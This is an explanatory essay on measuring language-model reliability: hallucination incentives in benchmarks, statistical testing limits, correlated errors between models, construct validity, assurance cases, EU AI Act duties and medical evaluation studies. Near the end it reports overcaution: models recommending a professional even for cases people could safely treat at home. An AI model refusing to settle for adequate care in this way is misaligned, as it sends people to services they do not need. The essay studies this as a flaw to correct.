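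Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training data is true. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how often the model will be asked about a fact it never saw. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing.

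Hallucination isn't inevitable in a finished product. A program that looks up answers in a checked database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Post-training could make models more likely to say "I don't know" when they don't know the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks give developers a reason not to train them this way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but may score it below an answer with minor errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human preferences can reward confident answers whether or not they are right. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

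### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model that is right with probability *p* expects to earn the following by answering:

p − (1 − p)k

The expected score from answering is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). On most benchmarks the penalty *k* is zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the tester sets *k* to *t* / (1 − *t*).

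| Confidence needed | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 10 right. Ordinary scoring, with one point per correct answer, ranks the second model higher, by 70 points to 60. If each wrong answer also loses 3 points, the second model's 30 errors reduce its score to −20, while the first model still has 60.

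Kalai and colleagues want the leading benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state in each question's instructions how confident a model must be to answer. They think extra hallucination tests would have little effect while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. Stating the threshold would also let testers check whether a model becomes more cautious as the threshold rises.

New scoring can't help much if a model's confidence doesn't indicate which of its answers are doubtful. A system that gives every answer 80% confidence would answer everything at a threshold of 75% and nothing at 90%. Rabanser and colleagues found that, for most models on τ-bench, keeping only the most confident results improved accuracy no more than picking results at random. Developers can also train models to decline, the approach examined in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), but such training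 needs some signal that separates the questions a model can answer correctly from those it can't.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" do not distinguish a trivial slip from a dangerous error, and they fit single facts better than long documents. In a discharge letter, a model's confidence may be high for the diagnosis but low for one dose, so the useful response is to write the letter and flag the dose. Document search reduces hallucinations, but ordinary scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

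For the same reasons, no single figure can describe how often current models hallucinate. A model that rarely gets Einstein's birthday wrong may invent one for somebody mentioned in a single obituary. A model can also lower its rate by declining more questions. The rate depends on the questions, whether the model can search, and how often it declines to answer, so a useful figure comes with those details. Rates for legal research tools therefore can't be carried over to medicine.

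The harm an error does depends on who acts on the answer. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, with no sign of doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. He bought a full-fare ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages. In a hospital, a wrong answer should count much more heavily. If the staff consider a wrong dose 99 times as bad as a right one is good, the assistant should give a dose only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. Checking that it meets this standard would require testing it on a great many cases, because even a system that just misses the standard makes only about one mistake per hundred answers.

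## How much testing would justify trust

Suppose a hospital tries its dosing assistant on 300 cases and finds no mistakes. The assistant could still be failing in up to about 1% of cases. If it fails on a share *p* of all cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

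p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, n tests without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded up from 2.996.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
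| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

A system has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If it fails on average once in 10,000 cases, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. A system ten times better would still fail at least once in about a quarter of such tests.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem with flight-control software, for which a common target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years of testing on 1,000 computers at once. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate such reliability.

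They also considered having several teams write separate programs to the same specification and combining the outputs by vote. If the programs fail independently, the chance that they fail together is the product of their individual failure rates, so each one needs much less testing. But nobody could confirm independence to the necessary precision without the testing this method was meant to avoid. Knight and Leveson had already found reason to doubt independence in 1986, when they tested 27 separately written programs on a million inputs and several programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

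Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose a tester has no initial opinion about the failure rate *p* and so treats every value as equally likely. After *n* clean cases, the chance that the next *n* are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. By the same reasoning, after a clean month, the chance that the following year is also clean is only about 1 in 13.

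Most medical and legal uses don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion, and a large company could afford to run 30,000 test cases. Whether the calculation applies to foundation models is less certain.

### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three depends on four premises:

1. The test cases are independent of one another.
2. They resemble the cases the system will meet in use.
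3. The system does not change after the test.
4. Whoever marks the answers recognizes every failure.

Testers can easily break the first premise by generating cases in bulk. Suppose a team writes 300 patient stories and has a model reword each one 100 times. If the assistant misreads a story in one wording, it will probably misread it in others. When cases come in groups of *m* whose results have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of cases is roughly:

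effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 questions provide about as much evidence as 600 independent ones. A test with no failures would then rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 200, rather than those above 1 in 10,000.

The second premise is hard to meet because people can ask a chatbot anything. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 27% took at least some of their questions from whatever source was convenient. They point out that problems from a calculator-free exam have numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so results on them would not predict performance with larger numbers. People also change how they use a system in response to how it performs. For example, staff who have had a good month with an assistant may start asking it harder questions. Fernandez-Llorca (2025)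 reviewed about 100 studies in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and criticized one-time tests for ignoring how models interact with people and other systems.

The third premise fails whenever the provider updates the model, and even harmless fine-tuning can change a model's safety. A clinic with 100 suitable cases a day would need 300 days to collect 30,000. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 in far less time. A clinic can avoid provider updates by running its own fixed copy of an open model, but its prompts and reference documents will still change.

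The fourth premise matters in two ways. If the marker catches a random 60% of failures, the tester needs 50,000 clean cases instead of 30,000, which is a lot of work but possible. But if the marker never recognizes one kind of failure, the tester can't learn how often it happens, however many cases they run.

Expert marking is slow, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 such studies. Where researchers compared the judge with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied considerably by task. The review also warns that a judge may share the weaknesses of the model it grades. Fixed answer keys have faults too. According to Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), researchers who evaluated thousands of benchmarks estimated that 5% could have serious flaws.

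### Different models, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the wrong options. Some of this overlap must come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. But models from the same company overlapped more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

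Models also fail on the same questions when the questions aren't multiple-choice. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on 17 of them (5.2%). A system that picks one of the models' answers could therefore score at most 94.8%. Chen's statistical model, fitted to how often each pair of models failed together, predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3% of the problems, so testing models in pairs can underestimate how often they all fail. The result rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

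Voting adds little under these conditions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for grouped cases, the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items, although nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong.

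### What a second check adds

A hospital might accept an imperfect model if something else catches its mistakes. The value of a second check depends on how the errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two systems that judge the same claims. If they wrongly accept shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both accept is:

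p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%:

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% |

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the paired models' written verdicts. At that level, both systems would miss four times as many errors as you would expect from multiplying their individual miss rates.

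Choosing the second model from another company barely helped. In tests where each model's verdict was read from its internal activity, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but they still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the activity, different-family pairs did slightly worse. Each model's accuracy matters as much as the correlation between their errors, so a more accurate checker may be a better choice than a more different one.

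Testers can find some shared errors without an answer key by asking models about opposite statements. A model that agrees, in separate questions, that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong once. If two models each accept both statements, they share an error. This method misses the errors of a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because its answers don't contradict each other.

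The same formula applies to a human checker. A person may be less likely than a second model to make the same mistakes as the first, but reviewers usually see the model's answer before forming their own view, which can pull them towards its mistakes. Suppose an assistant makes errors in 2% of letters and a reviewer misses 10% of errors in ordinary letters. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 0.2% of letters will still contain an error after review. If the assistant's errors are unusually plausible and the reviewer misses half of them, the true figure is 1%.

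Some errors are almost impossible to catch by reading a model's draft. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes a fabricated citation, which a lawyer can look up, from a controlling case that the model left out. Nothing in the draft points to the missing case, so the reviewer has to repeat the research to find it. Williams found that the New York court system's rules and guidance on AI treat careful human review as sufficient protection, without evidence of how often reviewers catch errors. Researchers can measure this by recording how often people accept a tool's correct answers and how often they reject its wrong ones.

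### Forecasts and comparisons

Testers may be able to learn about rare failures before seeing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated the probability that a model would respond to each of many test queries in a particular harmful way. Two queries may both produce harmless answers in practice, even though the chance of a harmful answer is one in a thousand for the first and one in a billion for the second. The highest probabilities in a sample grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger, and the paper extended that trend to forecast risks for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested.

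This gets more information from each case than a pass-fail record does. But the forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so the second premise still has to hold. Someone also has to name the harmful behaviour in advance.

Another reply is that absolute limits are the wrong standard. Doctors and lawyers make mistakes too, so a system that makes fewer would be an improvement even if it failed far more often than once in 10,000 cases. The usual formula for the number of cases needed in each arm of a comparison is:

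n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 cases per arm. A large hospital could supply that many, but rarer errors require far more. Detecting a fall from 0.02% to 0.01% would take about 235,000 per arm.

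Comparison with people is a fairer standard for most uses, because refusing a tool leaves patients and clients with the errors of current practice. But a model with a lower average error rate can still make worse individual errors, so the comparison should count dangerous mistakes separately. Human mistakes are also spread across many people with different blind spots, while a mistake in a widely used model can recur in every hospital that uses it. A trial at one hospital would measure the average benefit but not this wider risk.

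### Whether a test measures what it claims to

A perfect statistical result is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a score is evidence about the ability or quality the test is supposed to measure. A multiple-choice exam might measure medical knowledge well but be a poor measure of how safely a model advises patients.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers presented at leading conferences up to 2024. The experts found weaknesses in almost all of them. Only about half of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Nearly half of the papers that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition.

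Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested the validity of benchmarks with an approach from psychology. Two tests of the same quality should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different qualities should agree less. They collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Reasoning tests and knowledge tests agreed with each other about as well as tests within each group did, so the two groups may not be measuring separate abilities. Tests that supposedly measured the same aspect of safety often disagreed. Some of those tests may be bad, or a word like "bias" may cover several different things. Scoring method also predicted agreement between tests better than subject did.

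Scores on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, may reflect how carefully a model reads as well as how biased it is. In one question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may an unbiased model that reads carelessly, and a biased model can still answer correctly if it notices that the information is missing. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning scores than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

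Nearly all the main safety benchmarks are in English, and translating them can also make them unreliable because a model's safeguards may fail in another language, according to 林 (2026) in *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂*. The article reports on research by members of the same Stanford group.

In medicine, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that researchers should check benchmarks made from licensing-exam questions against the real tasks they stand for. Whether a test is good enough can also depend on how its score will be used. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models. The best one got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness when it had to write its own answers.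 The models ranked in almost the same order in both formats. A law firm could reasonably use the cheaper multiple-choice test to decide which model to try first, but not to estimate how often its written answers will be right.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers ask what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. For example, an exam score does not match a claim that a model can advise patients.

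### The ladder of evidence

Foundation models can be tested in settings progressively closer to real use. Each setting provides evidence that the previous one could not, but testing there usually takes more resources.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How well a model answers fixed questions, compared with other models | How it handles incomplete or unusual cases, or what people do with its answers |
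| Simulated case | Whether it can manage a whole task, including staged emergencies | Whether real patients and clients behave like the simulated ones |
| Silent running | How often it errs on current, real cases, at no risk to anyone | How its answers would affect decisions |
| Randomized trial | Whether people do better with the system than without it | Very rare harms, or results at other sites and with later versions |
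| Monitoring in use | Rare failures and changes over time | Failures nobody notices, or what would have happened without the system |

Simulation is the best way to look for rare dangers. A hospital that sees a particular drug reaction twice a year can simulate 500 cases of it in a week. Because the testers choose difficult cases, the failure rate on such a test differs from the failure rate in use. To estimate the rate in use from the test results, they need to know how common each kind of case is in practice.

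In silent running, also called shadow mode, the system processes each new case while staff work as usual without seeing its answers. A clinic with 100 cases a day would have 3,000 in a month. Comparing the system's answers with the staff's decisions isn't enough, because the staff may have been wrong. Experts also need to review the disagreements and a sample of the agreements.

A randomized trial is the first step that measures a system's effect on people, because chance decides who gets it and the groups are otherwise alike. Trials are usually too small to rule out rare harms. If 2,000 patients use a system and none is seriously harmed, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.15%.

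Monitoring can cover far more cases, but it requires counting uses as well as failures. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when four companies' self-driving test cars in California dropped out of autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by total events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. Waymo's rate also seemed to be falling slightly, but the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for how unevenly the events occurred. If a hospital records complaints about an assistant but not how often staff use it, it can't tell whether a rise in complaints means the assistant is getting worse or staff are using it more.

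### The assurance case

No single test covers all of this, so engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways combine evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. It starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. Pan and colleagues recommend a version for AI that includes a monitoring plan, the system's limits, and the changes that would require new tests.

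A hospital might claim, for example, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 discharge letters will reach a patient with a dangerous medication error. It could support this with three smaller claims:

1. The assistant puts a dangerous error into no more than 1% of letters.
2. The pharmacist who checks the letters misses no more than 10% of those errors.
3. The hospital will notice if either figure gets worse.

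Multiplying the first two rates gives 1 in 1,000. This step is valid even if the pharmacist and the assistant tend to make similar mistakes, because the second claim is about errors the assistant actually makes. A catch rate measured on other people's letters wouldn't justify this step.

This argument also has a practical difficulty. To show that the pharmacist misses no more than 10% of the assistant's errors, the hospital needs a sample of about 30 errors, and the pharmacist must catch them all. If the assistant errs in 1% of letters, finding 30 errors takes about 3,000 letters, as many as testing the main claim directly would take. The hospital could save time by planting errors, but only if they resembled the assistant's own and the pharmacist didn't know to look for them.

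An assurance case can still be wrong, especially if the people who write it have already decided on the conclusion. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official review found that those who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Independent reviewers who look for hazards missing from the case are therefore as important as the case itself.

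### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do much of what an assurance case involves. High-risk systems include AI that courts use to research and interpret facts and law, AI that prioritizes emergency patients, and AI in medical devices that need outside assessment before sale. A law firm's AI research assistant is not on the list, although its errors can also end up in court.

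The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, and build in automatic logging. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and are made aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and its instructions must state its accuracy. After release, the provider must monitor performance and report serious incidents. Organizations that use the system also have duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it.

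The Act requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's purpose, but it doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a number of test cases. One provider could choose a limit of 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, and each would have to justify its choice. Providers must document their evidence, but they don't have to connect it in a single argument that the system is safe enough.

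These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as courts and emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Before the duties start, hospitals and courts that want this kind of evidence will mostly have to ask for it themselves or rely on other laws, such as the existing rules for medical devices.

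## The evidence in medicine

Most of the evidence on medical language models comes from test scores. Far fewer studies look at people using the models, and only a handful of trials involve real patients. The results get less impressive as the studies get closer to patient care. Models often beat doctors on written cases, but in a trial with more than 9,000 patients at Kenyan clinics, giving clinicians a model produced no clear improvement in patients' health.

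### Written cases

Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, but those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which they would normally have in practice.

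Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center came closer to normal conditions by giving a model unprocessed records from a real emergency room. The model also outperformed physicians on this test, including on triage, according to OnPage's *AI matched or beat physicians on real-world clinical reasoning*. The researchers concluded that the results justify prospective trials in patient care.

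*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that most comparisons between models and physicians use simulated or structured cases and do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. By the time a case is written up, a doctor has decided what to ask, examined the patient and left out whatever seemed irrelevant. The writer has also usually picked a case with a definite answer.

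Models look much weaker when they have to work from less information. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes how a team at Mass General Brigham gave 21 general-purpose models 29 standard cases in stages. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* reports that every model failed on more than 80% of the questions that asked for a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. The scoring was harsh, since any answer that wasn't fully correct counted as a failure, even a list missing only one condition. Still, a model can be good at naming the final diagnosis once all the facts are in without being good at drawing up that list.

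Supporters of medical AI often object that negative studies test old models. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes this objection being used to dismiss an analysis of 83 studies. The analysis found no clear AI advantage, but 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is a fair reason not to apply the old result to a new model, but it doesn't show that the new model does better in a clinic, which still has to be tested.

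### General models against medical products

Many doctors use products made for them instead of a general chatbot. An estimated 40% of US physicians use OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions from the medical literature, according to company figures cited in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). In a June 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared three general models with OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI. The table gives the scores that Dennstädt reports in *Medicine*.

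| System | MedQA (% right) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries from doctors (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The first two columns deserve the least weight. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have been trained on the questions and answers, as the paper's peer reviewers pointed out. On MedQA, Claude's lead over OpenEvidence is only three questions out of 500. OpenAI created HealthBench, and its own model scored highest on it. HealthBench scores also vary widely between studies. Chen and colleagues gave the much newer GPT-6 Astra only 57.8, so the scores here can't be compared with theirs.

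The last column is better evidence. The team took 100 questions that doctors at NYU had put to a chatbot and had 12 physicians rate the answers, three to each answer, without knowing which system wrote them. The general models scored higher on average and on most individual questions. But the gap is under half a point on a four-point scale, and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that such ratings favour general models because they write more fluently. UpToDate also declined 19% of the questions, against 1% to 3% for the general models. Declining is sometimes the right response, though a doctor may find it annoying.

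Physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between the systems, but in comments the reviewers often noted safety-relevant omissions by OpenEvidence and Google. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* quotes the researchers as writing that the clinical tools "are likely safe for routine use". A hundred questions are too few to support that, because even if none of the answers had been dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three.

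OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann replied that the team had followed the disclosure rules and that it stood by the results. A later preprint found OpenEvidence better than the general models, but OpenEvidence helped collect the data and paid the physicians who did the rating.

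The ranking has probably changed since. In September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that a new OpenEvidence model had answered every MedQA question correctly. On the same day, UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) described mistakes pharmacy researchers had found in OpenEvidence's answers about medicines, including misread research and a dangerously high dose. The two reports may concern different versions, but a perfect exam score is a very poor measure of how often a tool gets a dose wrong.

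### When the supplied evidence is poor

Products like OpenEvidence depend on the documents they retrieve, so it matters how a model behaves when those documents are incomplete or distracting. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. All the models ran on the researchers' own computers, so the study doesn't cover products such as ChatGPT.

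A radiologist labelled every wrong option in advance by whether choosing it could plausibly lead to harm, delay or serious mismanagement. Choosing an option that could counted as a high-risk error. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, and they used the term "dangerous overconfidence" for cases where a model kept giving the same dangerous answer. The table gives average percentages across all 34 models.

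| What the model received | Right answers | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| A clinician's summary of the relevant facts | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| The same summary plus one distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Text from one search of a radiology website | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| A report from a multi-step search of that website | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |

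The multi-step search produced more right answers than the single search but also slightly more high-risk errors, so a hospital that chose between them on accuracy would have picked the more dangerous one. The clinicians' summaries worked far better than either search. No real product could supply them, because the clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote them, but they show how much room there is for better retrieval. Filling the prompt with as much retrieved text as it could hold got 74.0% of answers right, barely more than asking the question alone, and took one and a half times as long.

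The dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions. On each of the 15 worst, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a high-risk answer when they had only the question. At the upper end, 33 of the 34 models made a dangerous mistake on the same question. By my calculation from those rates, the 15 questions account for at least a third of all high-risk errors in that condition.

Asking several models and taking a vote wouldn't remove such errors. In the groups of three that Wind and colleagues tested, all three models picked the same wrong answer on about 6% of questions.

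Sometimes the right answer isn't among the options because nobody has thought of it yet. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) imitated this by replacing the right answer in multiple-choice questions with "None of the above". On difficult real cases from a medical journal, with three wrong options left, GPT-5.2 picked "None of the above" about half the time and GPT-4o did so 30% of the time. The rest of the time, they chose a wrong diagnosis.

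When the alternative to choosing a diagnosis was "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it only 25% of the time, the rate expected from random choice among four options. When it was "I need assistance", the figure was 20%. Guo and colleagues treat the three phrases as equivalent, which isn't quite right, because ruling out every option takes some knowledge. But the model chose a wrong diagnosis in most of these cases, and a doctor who had overlooked the right one would have received no warning. Larger models in the Gemma and Llama families were better at finding the right answer when it was listed, but their ability to reject wrong answers didn't improve as much.

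### What the advice would cost

A medically defensible care plan can still be a bad one. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026), published in *NEJM AI*, compared physicians' orders from 200 US patient visits with care plans that 24 AI systems produced from the anonymized records. The tests and referrals the models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those the physicians had ordered. Hi-News.ru's *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи. В чём подвох?* (2026) puts the figures at $314 and $97, and reports that models suggested tests even where the doctor saw no reason for any. At those prices, a clinic with 100 patients a day would spend about $21,700 more daily if it followed the models' plans.

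The models weren't necessarily wrong. Nobody ordered the extra tests, so we don't know whether any would have found disease that the doctors missed. But unnecessary tests also cause false alarms and lead to further procedures. One likely reason for the difference is that a doctor can examine the patient and ask them to come back in a few days if they're no better, whereas a model working from a record has only one chance to recommend tests.

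The Microsoft system, by contrast, worked within a budget of $8,000 a case, and its diagnoses cost 19.1% less than the physicians'. So the high cost may not be a fixed trait of language models, although these were very hard cases, in which doctors order many tests, and most ordinary visits need few or none. A hospital could try giving its assistant a budget, but it would have to check that the assistant didn't start leaving out tests that patients needed.

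### Members of the public

The best study of ordinary people using chatbots for medical advice is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios, such as the sudden onset of a terrible headache, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

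Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot were just as good at choosing an action and significantly better at naming a condition.

The conversations show where the models' knowledge went missing:

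| Share of cases in which a relevant condition appeared (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Anywhere in the conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| The participant's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

The first loss happened because people left out necessary information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of it, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. The second loss happened because people couldn't tell good suggestions from bad. The models proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third were right. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which only 38.7% were right, so their selection was hardly more accurate than the models' whole list.

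The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants would not have revealed this. Bean and colleagues scored the same models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where the people using it scored below 20%. When they replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to those of the real participants.

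All three models date from 2024, and the participants were only imagining an illness. A newer model may well ask better questions, but its exam scores aren't evidence of that, since exam scores didn't predict the results here.

### How urgent is it?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. Researchers soon tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, for 960 answers. It sent patients with stroke and severe allergic reactions to the emergency department. But UNMC's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. For example, it advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within a day or so, to see someone within 24 to 48 hours.

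According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that people don't use the product this way and are meant to ask follow-up questions and add context. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly supports this objection. It describes a partial repeat of the test with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using both exam-style prompts and messages written as a patient would write them, and attributes some of the failures to the exam format. The repeat did not include ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available where the researchers live. Follow-up questions also don't fully solve the problem, because participants in Bean and colleagues' study could ask as many as they liked and still did badly.

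Other tests found models too cautious. In HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, none of the 13 cases that people could safely treat at home was recognized by every model on every run, and most models always recommended seeing a professional. The two findings are compatible, because a model that leans towards "see a doctor in the next day or two" will be too cautious about a cold and not cautious enough about ketoacidosis. Making it more cautious in every case would fix the dangerous errors but would also send more people with colds to hospital, so developers need to make it better at telling mild cases from urgent ones.

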